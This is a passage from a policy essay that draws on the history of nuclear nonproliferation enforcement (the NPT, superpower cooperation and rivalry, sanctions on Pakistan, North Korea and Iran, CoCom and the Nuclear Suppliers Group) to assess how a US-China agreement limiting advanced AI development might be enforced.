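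States differ in how much they want nuclear weapons. A single treaty is easy to negotiate, but a reward large enough to persuade a very reluctant state would give the others more than they need. Separate deals avoid this waste, but each takes time and effort. Verdier concludes that the most efficient approach is to write a treaty for states that need little persuading, add private deals for those that need more, and leave out states that demand too much, punishing them where that is worthwhile.

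NPT membership fits this pattern fairly well. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco had no nuclear ambitions and ratified quickly, since joining gave them access to American fuel for research reactors. The United States also promised to defend most European members of NATO, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and the Soviet Union protected its allies in eastern Europe in the same way. Egypt gave up its interest in the bomb after American diplomacy that included an assurance about Israel's intentions. Argentina and Brazil stayed outside for decades, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Verdier also found that whether a state joined was statistically related to how much it would give up by complying and to the private incentives it received.

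The treaty's own benefits may have mattered less than either model suggests. In *Forum, No. 8*, Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015) discuss historical research that casts doubt on the idea of a grand bargain. One of the historians, Dane Swango, argues that the American promise of civilian nuclear technology was hardly a concession, because the United States already provided such help where it suited its interests and continued to do so. Francis Gavin doubts that either superpower took its duties on technology and disarmament very seriously. At the treaty's first review conference in 1975, non-nuclear members complained loudly about the lack of disarmament, but they stayed in the treaty.

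If these historians are right, offers of protection did more than offers of reactors to persuade states not to build nuclear weapons. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil 2026) describes American protection in exchange for renouncing the bomb as a central part of how Washington has managed its alliances for seven decades. The published AI proposals mostly offer supervised chips, technical help and a share in AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues also mention security, but a country worried about a neighbour's AI programme would want to know who would protect it and how.

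Verdier's model makes an important assumption by treating the nuclear powers as a single player, and it does not try to explain why they stayed united. He does mention that the United States and the Soviet Union were helped by their joint near-monopoly on nuclear fuel, which lasted until 1977. It let them require inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, even if the buyer had not signed the treaty. Either could have undercut the other by selling on easier terms. Control of AI chips is more lopsided, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply and China is the main customer they are trying to exclude.

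### West Germany, and why the superpowers came to terms

In the 1950s the United States tried to discourage its European allies from building an independent nuclear force, partly by sharing its own weapons. It stationed them in Europe and gave allied forces some part in handling them. In 1960 a congressional committee found that American control of the weapons had become dangerously weak at some bases. The United States also promoted a multilateral force, a NATO fleet carrying nuclear missiles under shared control, which would have given West Germany a role.

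The Soviet Union was determined to keep West Germany from gaining control of nuclear weapons through the nuclear-armed fleet that the United States had proposed sharing with its NATO allies. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and its division was central to the Cold War in Europe. The negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) therefore centered on Article I, which forbids nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone else. After the two superpowers agreed on its wording and the United States gave up the shared fleet, they worked together to get other states to sign.

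Nuti quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat said an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war. The Soviet Union objected when India criticised the draft treaty in the late 1960s, because it feared that West Germany would follow India's example. It did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, which came after West Germany had signed the treaty.

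Nuti takes this as evidence that Coe and Vaynman have the causes in the wrong order. He thinks trouble with France and China had some influence, but the decisive change was strategic parity. As Soviet missiles became able to reach the United States, and after the crises over Berlin and Cuba, the US government began to see sharing nuclear weapons with allies as reckless. Both superpowers wanted to stabilise their confrontation and settle the situation in Europe. Their cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons was partly a result of that change.

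Coe also has good evidence on the American side. President Johnson set up a committee under Roswell Gilpatric to review policy on the spread of nuclear weapons. The committee observed that the United States would lose influence over allies that got the bomb, and that American efforts could succeed only with Soviet help. Nicholas Miller, whose book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) was the subject of the roundtable, puts more weight on China's first nuclear test in 1964, which made American officials fear that one new nuclear state would lead to another. Coe replies that Kennedy had begun to tighten policy in 1961, after France's first test but well before China's.

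The explanations are partly compatible. In the invented example, every new nuclear state harmed each superpower by 3 units, but the Soviet diplomat's remarks suggest that Moscow would have put the harm from a nuclear-armed West Germany at 20 and from a nuclear-armed India near zero. A loss of 20 would have been worth preventing alone, but Moscow had little influence over West Germany short of war, while the United States was West Germany's protector. So even if the Soviet Union cared mainly about West Germany, it needed American cooperation, and West Germany could more easily sign a treaty that applied to every country than one that singled it out.

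Nuti's account is the less encouraging one for AI. If he is right, the United States and China would enforce limits on third countries only after each became frightened enough of the other's AI to want to stabilise their rivalry. They do not seem to have reached that point yet, if McGuire is right that China still believes it can catch up.

The superpowers began cooperating before they reached full parity, though. They helped create the IAEA in the 1950s and agreed in 1963 to stop most nuclear tests. Both steps came before the NPT and required less of them than the treaty did. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another reviewer in the forum, asks how this earlier cooperation fits Coe and Vaynman's account. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 requires even less than those early steps.

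### Joint action, and discipline within each camp

The superpowers' clearest act of joint enforcement came in August 1977, when Soviet officials warned the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed that there was a test site. The United States and several western European governments pressed South Africa to stop, and it did not carry out the test.

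Moscow had noticed the site but had little influence over South Africa's strongly anti-communist government. Western governments had that influence but needed the Soviet warning, and Moscow had to trust its rival to act on it. The success was limited, because South Africa went on to build a small nuclear arsenal before giving it up. Still, it never tested or openly declared a weapon, which the historian Hal Brands credits partly to American pressure.

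In other cases a superpower pressured its own ally. South Korea announced in the 1970s that it would buy a reprocessing plant from France. Such a plant separates plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, from spent reactor fuel. The United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction in South Korea. It also promised to keep its troops in the country, which addressed the fear that had made the bomb attractive. The purchase fell through. Verdier describes a similar episode in Taiwan in 1975 and 1976. The United States could threaten a great deal in both places because it provided so much.

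The Soviet Union did much the same with North Korea, which joined the NPT in December 1985 after Moscow pressured it and offered nuclear power reactors in return. Joining put a reluctant Soviet ally under the treaty's obligations, which the United States could not have achieved by itself, but it did not end North Korea's interest in the bomb.

These allied cases are weaker evidence of collusion than the South African one. The United States had its own reasons to stop South Korea, whatever the Soviet Union did. American officials feared that a South Korean bomb might lead the Soviets or the Chinese to give nuclear weapons to North Korea. Showing that the superpowers colluded would require a case in which the rival could have helped the target resist pressure but chose not to. Moscow was never likely to become South Korea's protector, so it gave up nothing by holding back there.

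Enforcing an AI agreement might still depend mostly on each power restraining its own allies. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea are among the countries best placed to follow the United States and China in AI, and all four are American allies. The United States would have to put pressure on them, while China would mainly contribute by refusing them chips and other help. That would count as joint enforcement, but it would be much harder politically for the United States, which would be straining its own alliances to keep an agreement with its chief rival, as allied governments would be quick to point out.

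### Deterring programmes before they start

Threats worked in South Korea and Taiwan, but their success was unusual. Miller counted 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions over a nuclear weapons programme that had already begun. The sanctions succeeded in three of them, as Matthew Fuhrmann reports in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues.

Miller argues that this figure is a misleading measure of what sanctions achieve. A government that expects painful sanctions, and would give in to them, has good reason not to start a programme. The governments that start one anyway have mostly decided that the bomb is worth being sanctioned for. Sanctions are therefore imposed on the states least likely to yield, and the 22 cases leave out the states that the threat of sanctions deterred.

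The threat to cut off support deters a state only if the state believes the United States will carry it out and depends on the United States enough to be hurt. Congress made the threat more credible in the mid-1970s by passing laws that committed the government to cut off support to states that took certain steps towards a bomb. Miller's statistical analysis and his case studies of France, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran support the argument that countries that relied on American trade, aid or troops became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the threat was credible.

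The argument also explains the exceptions. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before Congress passed the laws and had not expected to be punished. Iraq and, at least for a time, Iran backed down because many countries joined the sanctions, which did more economic damage than either had expected. The United States cannot surprise a state in this way without the help of the state's other trading partners, which is a good argument for having China take part in sanctions over AI.

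Miller's reviewers accept that American sanctions helped, but some doubt that he has separated their effect from that of other measures. The NPT entered into force in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, close to the date of the American laws. Miller's result holds when he controls for whether each state had ratified the NPT, but Fuhrmann notes that the treaty's existence could still have changed how all states behaved, members or not. Coe disputes Miller's finding that rewards work less well than sanctions. He thinks France and Pakistan ignored American offers because they expected to get the benefits whether or not they stopped their weapons programs.

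If deterrence works mainly before a programme starts, the timing of an AI agreement matters a great deal. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training at a scale that developers have already passed many times. Where companies were already training at that scale, the United States and China would be trying to stop existing programmes, and nuclear sanctions usually failed at that stage. A ban aimed only at superintelligence would come earlier in the programmes it was meant to prevent, so it would have a better chance of deterring them.

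Governments also have to believe that the threat will last. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that the conditions behind America's past success against the spread of nuclear weapons are all weakening, and that Washington will have to offer more in any deals it makes. According to Chevreuil, the exchange of protection for restraint has been under re-examination since Trump's first term. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, wrote in January 2026 that Russia and China now undermine sanctions they once supported. In 2017, Macdonald had asked whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. A government considering a forbidden nuclear weapons programme today has more reason than governments did in the past to expect that one great power will help it withstand pressure from another.

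## Where did pressure against nuclear programmes fail, and why?

Disagreement between great powers protected nuclear programmes during the Cold War too, and China gained most from it. In 1963 the United States asked the Soviet Union to help stop the Chinese bomb, but didn't get its help. In 1969 a Soviet official asked how the United States would react if his country destroyed China's nuclear facilities, and the United States didn't support the idea.

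### Rivals that would not act together

One of Kennedy's advisers recalled that the president expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. The Soviet Union had fallen out with China and stopped helping its nuclear programme, so Kennedy thought Soviet leaders might share his fear. His envoy Averell Harriman suggested an understanding with them about Germany and China (Burr and Richelson, 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*). Under his proposal, treaties against nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons would ease Soviet worries about a German bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union could then compel China to stop, if necessary by threatening to destroy its facilities.

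In April 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to pressure China, from propaganda and blockade to sabotage and air attack. Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, considered the open use of American force unrealistic. China might sign a test ban under pressure and then ignore it, and an American attack could start a wider war. He thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered.

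When Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised China with the Soviet ambassador in May, the ambassador complained about the proposed NATO nuclear fleet. A Pentagon official concluded that Moscow would never join in measures against China unless the United States dropped or changed that plan. Kennedy was willing to consider this, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved. The United States eventually gave up the fleet, but by then China had the bomb.

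Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban. China was such a delicate subject that he and the British agreed he should speak alone with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about it, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. Kennedy told him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Accepting American action would have been enough for joint enforcement, but Khrushchev would not discuss it. He predicted that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, and he would not isolate Beijing while France was also refusing to join the test ban. Burr and Richelson add that he could hardly have risked plotting against a fellow communist state, however bitter their quarrel.

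American officials kept looking for a way to stop China's nuclear programme. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, later remembered Kennedy wondering aloud about using an unmarked aircraft to destroy the Chinese plants. *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), on the history website Unredacted, cites his account as evidence that officials were even interested in arranging an "accidental" bombing with Moscow. They also discussed a commando raid with Taiwan's government, though Kennedy doubted that anyone could fly 300 to 500 men so far inland without losing the aircraft. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing in December 1963, but it required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack instead.

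Meanwhile, a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia and that an attack without Soviet cooperation would do serious political damage. China tested its bomb without interference on 16 October 1964, during an American election campaign.

The United States also knew too little about China's programme. Its analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They thought the plant at Lanzhou was too small to enrich uranium for weapons, but it was months away from doing so. China's first bomb used enriched uranium. Soviet officials, whose country had assisted the programme in the 1950s, might have corrected some of these mistakes. A rival that refuses to cooperate can therefore deprive an enforcer of evidence as well as support. The Soviet warning about South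 Africa, in which a rival did share evidence, also suggests this.

By 1969 the positions had changed. In March, Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River, and the first clash killed about 50 Soviet soldiers. The Soviet Union then combined offers to negotiate with hints that it might strike China's nuclear facilities, according to *Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, by the American research organisation CNA. In August, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover, asked a State Department official "pointblank" how the United States would respond to such a strike, according to a declassified American report held by the National Security Archive.

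*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) leaves open whether Davydov was testing the reaction to a real plan, trying to frighten China, or both. The State Department treated his question as a curiosity and put the chance of an attack below 50 percent. Henry Kissinger, now the national security adviser, disagreed, saying the Soviets would not ask such a thing lightly. William Hyland, on Kissinger's staff, thought a limited war between the Soviet Union and China might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons for the United States.

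But President Nixon and Kissinger were secretly trying to open relations with Beijing through Pakistan and Romania. Allen Whiting, a China scholar, advised Kissinger that the Soviet threat gave China a reason to want American friendship. The State Department's outside consultants warned against "any whiff of collusion" with Moscow. Washington now had more to gain from a counterweight to the Soviet Union than from ridding China of nuclear weapons.

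In both years, the government that received the approach had its own reasons not to drive China away. A third country large enough to matter in the rivalry between the United States and China could benefit from the same hesitation. If both were trying to win India's support, for example, neither would want to be the one that threatened its AI laboratories.

### Enforcers with more pressing aims

In 1961 George McGhee, head of policy planning in Kennedy's State Department, suggested encouraging India, and perhaps helping it, to test a bomb before China did. Rusk refused, saying that helping another state get the bomb would start the United States down "a jungle path from which I see no exit". The United States kept to its general policy of opposing the spread of nuclear weapons in this case, but held to it less firmly with Israel and Pakistan.

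In July 1963 Kennedy warned Israel's new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that Israel would seriously jeopardise American support if it did not allow regular inspections of its reactor, according to The Times of Israel's *Kennedy warned Eshkol US support was 'jeopardized' without nuclear inspections*. The United States also offered aid and security guarantees, but by 1969 it had concluded that Israel had a weapon. Kissinger believed that no Israeli prime minister could survive politically after giving up such an advantage, and wrote that the United States could not control the Israeli programme and "may not want to try to". That September, Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that Israel would not test or announce a weapon. In return, Washington seems to have stopped pressing Israel to join the NPT.

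Pakistan is a clearer case of an enforcer changing its priorities. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 because Pakistan was building a plant to enrich uranium. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid, and Congress waived the law that barred it. From 1985 Congress required the president to certify each year, as a condition of aid, that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Presidents did so until 1990, by which time the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. The United States then cut off aid again, but too late to stop the programme, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

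Pakistan's leaders could see that the Americans opposed their nuclear programme but cared more about Afghanistan. A law that requires punishment is supposed to prevent a government from waiving it when other goals matter more, but the legislators who pass such a law can also suspend it.

Enforcers may also be more lenient toward states that otherwise support nonproliferation. In *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, Kaplow used states' membership of nuclear agreements to estimate how strongly each supported nonproliferation. Among states that sought nuclear weapons, the stronger supporters were less likely to suffer sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities. Kaplow's explanation is that other governments expect such a state to respond to milder pressure, or to be less dangerous if it acquires nuclear weapons.

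The same reasoning could slow enforcement against members of an AI agreement. A member with a good record that began a forbidden training run might get time to explain itself, while an outsider would face sanctions at once. Waiting makes sense when a nuclear programme takes ten years to produce a weapon, but it would be much riskier if a training run could produce a dangerous system within weeks. A government planning to cheat might also join the agreement partly to gain that time.

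### Why an enforcer might hide a violation

The understanding with Israel depended on secrecy. Kissinger argued that public knowledge of the Israeli bomb was almost as dangerous as the bomb itself. If Israel's neighbours knew for certain that it had the bomb, they might ask the Soviet Union for nuclear protection or try to build weapons of their own. Officials also worried that more distant states would see that the new rule against nuclear weapons was weak.

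Political scientists have since modelled the choice an enforcer faces when it discovers that one state has broken the rules and must decide whether to tell another. If exposure would help to make the violator stop, the enforcer should reveal what it knows. If the violator would carry on regardless, the enforcer does better to keep quiet, because the news might only lead the other state to arm, either because it feels threatened or because it has learned that violators suffer little. If the other state would not react, the enforcer gains little from secrecy and risks some embarrassment when the truth comes out.

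Declassified American records fit this pattern fairly well. American officials withheld what they knew about the programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq, because they did not expect to stop these programmes and feared that other states would follow. They also doubted they could stop Brazil and Argentina, but shared information about them because they saw less danger that other states would react. They expected pressure to work in South Korea and Taiwan, so they used publicity as part of it.

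Favouritism towards allies cannot alone explain where pressure failed, since neither India nor Iraq was an American ally. But in the cases of Israel and Pakistan, favouritism is hard to separate from the state's own unwillingness to yield, because whether a state yields depends partly on how hard the enforcer is willing to push. When an official judges that an ally is unlikely to give in, that may be true partly because the official has already ruled out a serious threat.

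An enforcer that conceals violations can protect an agreement for a while but weaken it later. Once members know that it sometimes does this, they can no longer take its silence as evidence that others are complying. A state might then arm against a programme that does not exist. Inspectors who report everything to every member reduce this danger, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not require that.

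The United States and China might want to shield their partners' AI projects. They would also face Kissinger's choice if they found a project they could not stop. Announcing it might persuade other governments to abandon the limits and start racing. Hiding it would leave those governments unprepared for the system the agreement was meant to prevent.

### A neighbour that China would not risk breaking

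North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within days and tightened them repeatedly until the end of 2017. China and Russia voted for every one of these sanctions resolutions, which eventually banned North Korea's coal exports and capped its oil imports. North Korea still carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

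China had more influence over North Korea than any other country did, because most of North Korea's trade was with China. But China also had the most to fear from using that influence fully, since sanctions harsh enough to force the government to disarm might have brought it down instead. The Quincy Institute's brief describes China's concern that a collapse would send refugees across the border. A collapse could also have led to a united Korea allied with the United States, with American troops much closer to China. North Korea's leaders therefore had good reason to expect China to hold back before the pressure threatened their survival.

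From 2018 China called for relief from the sanctions on North Korea. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American proposal for new sanctions after North Korean missile tests. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored existing sanctions, while China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remained in force, but the Security Council had lost its independent investigators. Russia was by then using North Korean weapons in its war against Ukraine, so it had an interest in ending reports about breaches.

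An AI agreement could lose its monitors in a similar way. If the United States or China changed its mind about enforcement, it could use its veto over the draft treaty's technical body to weaken the inspectors without formally leaving the agreement.

### Threats without a believable way out

Even a united group of enforcers can fail if the target expects to be punished whatever it does. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) reports that American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the method of counting. Analysts usually ask whether the target believed the threat and whether the punishment was severe enough. Pauly argues that the target must also believe it can avoid the punishment by giving in.

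Strengthening one of these beliefs can weaken the other, which he calls the assurance dilemma. A president who gets Congress to write sanctions into law shows that the threat is serious, but the target may doubt that a later Congress will lift the sanctions.

A harsher threat can work less well if it makes the target more likely to expect punishment even after stopping. Suppose a government values its weapons programme at 6 units and expects a punishment of 10 units, with a probability of 90% if it continues and 10% if it stops. Stopping reduces its expected loss from 9 to 1, a saving of 8, which is more than the programme is worth, so it stops. Now suppose the enforcer raises the punishment to 15, but in a way that makes the government think it has a 60% chance of being punished even if it stops. The chance if it continues is still 90%, so its expected loss is 13.5 if it continues and 9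 if it stops. Stopping now saves only 4.5, which is less than the programme is worth, so it continues.

According to Pauly, a target may expect punishment even after giving in, because the enforcer may have other complaints against it, a different enforcer may attack it anyway, or a concession may expose past misconduct and invite new demands. Enforcers can reassure the target by tying each punishment to a separate demand, restraining those who might spoil a deal, and showing the target what they already know. The reassurance doesn't have to be perfect, because governments will accept some risk to avoid severe harm. But American leaders seem to neglect the problem. Pauly found that the country's published national security strategies contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances that a target won't be punished if it complies.

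Libya shows how events after a settlement can damage later efforts to stop other nuclear programmes. In December 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed with the United States and Britain to give up his nuclear weapons programme, and Libya's relations with both improved. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. NATO intervened because he was attacking Libyans, even though he had kept his nuclear promise. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korean officials said publicly that giving up the programme had not protected Libya from attack.

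Iran had more direct experience of a deal that did not last. In 2015 it reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted closer inspections and limits on its uranium enrichment, and the other parties lifted sanctions related to its nuclear programme. The agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in other countries. This was close to Pauly's advice to separate demands, but critics in the United States considered the omission a serious fault.

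President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the International Atomic Energy Agency was reporting that Iran had kept to the deal's limits. His administration then demanded changes to Iran's missile programme and regional policy as well. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level used in most weapons.

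Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, while the United States and Iran were holding talks. Nine days later, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Concessions to Washington could have protected Iran only if Washington was willing and able to restrain Israel. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had visited Iran's main enrichment plants, so Iranian officials could argue that openness had helped their enemies choose targets. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. The strikes had damaged Iran's facilities, but in the following months inspectors could not verify what had happened to its highly enriched uranium.

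In August Britain, France and Germany started a procedure to bring back the UN sanctions that the Security Council had lifted under the 2015 agreement. The agreement's negotiators had designed the procedure so that no permanent member could veto it. The three governments say the sanctions returned at the end of September, but China and Russia rejected the step as legally invalid. The negotiators had no way to make those two countries enforce sanctions they did not accept.

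In September 2026, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, but they left open which sanctions apply and who may use force. Their governments had disagreed on both questions in 2025.

Third countries would have similar doubts about the United States and China. Both have demands about trade, military bases and Taiwan that could outlast a dispute over AI. The draft treaty requires an attacker to state what would make it stop, which is a useful assurance in Pauly's terms. But any member could attack, so a government that satisfied both powers could still fear a hostile neighbour unless the two made clear that they would restrain that neighbour.

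### The decline of great-power cooperation

According to the Quincy Institute brief, the quarrel over Iran is part of a wider decline in cooperation among the major powers. Russia has relied on Iran and North Korea for weapons in the Ukraine war and refuses to use its ties with them to help negotiations. China agreed a 25-year cooperation plan with Iran in 2021, and its imports of Iranian oil are more than double their pre-2020 level. The 2022 NPT review conference ended without agreement. The United States also contributed to the decline by leaving the 2015 deal and bombing Iran, which gave the other powers reason to doubt its commitment to a joint approach.

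According to the brief, Russia and China still share an interest with the United States in restraining the North Korean and Iranian programmes, because American allies near their borders may otherwise build nuclear weapons or host more American ones. Past agreements, including the NPT, often came at times of tension. These are reasonable grounds to think cooperation could recover. But this shared interest did not prevent cooperation from declining, perhaps because the war in Ukraine and the rivalry with the United States seemed more urgent.

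*Durable institution under fire*, an article on the future of the NPT, points to the growing number of great powers. Agreement is harder when more governments have to consent, and states that dislike American rules can now turn to Moscow or Beijing for support. The article also suggests that smaller states might benefit by gaining more influence and getting fairer rules.

Limits on AI may be easier to enforce in this respect, because only two countries lead the field. Russia could not replace American and Chinese suppliers of AI chips, but it could veto Security Council sanctions or offer trade and military protection to a country under pressure.

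### Four failures would be too many

More than 30 states have explored the nuclear option, according to *Durable institution under fire*, and nine now have nuclear weapons. The NPT recognises five of the nine as nuclear-weapon states. The other four are India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Excluding the recognised five, at most about one in six of the states that explored the option has an arsenal today. This is a good record for a policy against weapons that governments badly wanted, although pressure deserves only part of the credit.

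The nuclear regime could survive these failures. The NPT remained in force after India's test in 1974, and a state with a few bombs still had to fear retaliation if it used them. If a single superintelligence could be fatal, as Scher and colleagues think, enforcers would have to succeed every time. Suppose 25 states were interested in building one and made their decisions independently. To keep the chance of any failure below 10%, the risk from each state would have to be about 0.4%, nearly forty times lower than one in six.

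A looser arrangement could still be worth having if delay would give researchers time to make AI safer, or if other countries could contain a dangerous system built in one country. Governments that believed this would accept an imperfect regime, much as they did with nuclear weapons.

Leaders who believed that one failure would be fatal might give up more to prevent it than their predecessors did, though the Chinese case gives some reason to doubt this. Kennedy's advisers said he considered a nuclear-armed China intolerable, yet his administration would not trade away the NATO fleet to win Soviet help. Robert Johnson argued at the time that such fears were exaggerated, and he proved right. A president reluctant to coerce an ally over AI could point to that example and hope that the warnings about AI were exaggerated too.

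## What have supplier clubs and other treaties achieved, and how far do they compare with AI?

Governments have also used trade restrictions to press outsiders to follow their rules. They did this through CoCom, the Western export-control committee of the Cold War, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. All four arrangements changed what many outsiders did, mostly without force. Complying with them also required outsiders to give up much less than limits on AI might.

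### CoCom and the neutral states

The United States and its NATO allies set up CoCom at meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950 to keep weapons, machine tools and other strategic goods from communist countries. Neutral countries could easily have undermined these controls, because Sweden and Switzerland made many of the same goods. CoCom's European members did not want to give up sales that a neutral competitor would take over.

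*No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how the United States got neutral Sweden and Switzerland to limit strategic exports to eastern Europe. Sweden agreed in October 1950 not to re-export Western strategic goods. The United States wanted limits on Swedish-made goods too, so it delayed and reduced sales of materials that Sweden needed, and Sweden gave way in June 1951. Switzerland had offered to cap its strategic exports to eastern Europe at their 1949–50 level. Britain and France were satisfied, but the United States blocked many Swiss purchases until Switzerland agreed, orally, to a lower limit. Both governments still called themselves neutral, and Sweden told companies that turned down eastern orders to blame a lack of capacity or raw materials.

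The United States accepted less cooperation from Finland, which bordered the Soviet Union, and from Austria, which Soviet troops partly occupied until 1955. Western officials feared that harsh controls would strengthen the communists there. Finland helped stop re-exports but kept selling its own tankers and copper to the Soviet Union. If the United States and China enforced AI limits together, they would have less reason to be this lenient, because a country under pressure could not side with one against the other.

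The neutrals had reasons to cooperate besides threats. Finnish industrialists were mostly strong anti-communists, and a British official thought the Swiss sincerely wanted to avoid helping the Russians. The neutrals also bargained badly because each dealt with Washington alone, whereas small CoCom members could combine against American demands. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings from neutral Sweden, for example, got them from NATO countries.

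Even so, neutral countries supplied about half of all non-communist exports to socialist Europe during the Korean War, and nearly 40 percent at the end of the 1950s. These figures cover all goods, so they do not show how many strategic items got through. In the 1980s, the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* found that some non-members had agreed to control re-exports of CoCom goods, but that most refused to control their own products. It concluded that CoCom could perhaps control only technologies that few friendly non-members could make themselves.

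### The Toshiba-Kongsberg breach

CoCom's best-known failure came from companies in two member states. In 1981 a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB bought four two-storey milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, to shape submarine propellers. The machines had nine independent axes of movement, and CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was selling a model with two, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls and claimed they were for simpler machines. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more milling machines, disguised as drilling machines.

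The two Toshiba contracts were worth about $28 million. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy, which now had to track much quieter submarines, ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the company claimed that the Soviets already had French equipment of this kind.

Bown (2023) points out that both companies designed and made their leading products outside the United States, where American export law did not reach. Washington therefore depended on Japan and Norway to punish them, and neither country had strong enough penalties, according to a US government account in the CIA's archive. Both countries tightened their laws after the scandal broke in 1987. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and the US Senate proposed banning Toshiba's products for up to five years.

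Norwegian police then discovered a much larger trade, in which French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Norway asked other governments for help, but only West Germany's cooperated.

An AI agreement would also depend on officials in countries whose companies profit from the forbidden sales. But a buyer would have to hide many more shipments than under CoCom, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, while eight machines were enough to equip a propeller factory.

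### When nuclear suppliers hold back

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Gheorghe asks why sellers of nuclear technology sometimes restrain themselves and sometimes undercut one another. A supplier that insists on strict inspections risks losing the contract to one that does not. The more suppliers there are, the better a buyer can exploit that risk. A buyer who wants four bidders can choose from 210 different groups if there are ten suppliers, but has only one possible group if there are four.

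In the 1950s, India skilfully used competition between nuclear suppliers to get better terms. It signed a nuclear agreement with France in 1951 and let other Western governments know that it had alternatives. Britain then provided a better reactor design and gave India more control over it. In 1955, while American officials were arranging another reactor near Bombay, the head of India's atomic energy commission visited Moscow, and India would not tell the Americans whether it had made a deal there. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to sell to India partly because each feared that the other would do too little to prevent an Indian bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test using a Canadian reactor and reprocessing technology of American origin.

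In response to the test, the superpowers began in 1975 to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of countries that sold nuclear technology. Both pressed France and West Germany, which had resisted, to join. Under the guidelines of January 1976, members were not to sell uranium enrichment or spent-fuel reprocessing plants to countries that had none. Members could still sell reactors, subject to inspection, so a country that only wanted electricity lost little.

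Members of the new club pressed sellers as well as buyers. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, the United States got France to promise to withdraw from the deal if someone compensated it for the lost sale. Canada threatened to withhold the reactors that South Korea also wanted.

Gheorghe argues that only great powers can organise a supplier cartel, and that their success depends on how many there are and how intensely they compete over security.

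| Great powers in the world | Intense rivalry | Mild rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| One | Does not arise | No rivalry: very strong controls, and the spread of weapons levels off |
| Two | Weak controls, steep growth | Strong controls, slower growth |
| More than two | Very weak controls, sharp rise | Limited controls, moderate rise |

She counts seven new nuclear states from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, a period when she considers superpower rivalry mild, and one from 1991 to 2014. But the first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union. Without them, the pace slowed only from one new nuclear state every six years to one every eight between the first two periods. The NPT and the American sanctions laws also date from the 1970s and may explain part of that slowdown. Her case studies are better evidence because they show particular sales falling through once suppliers coordinated.

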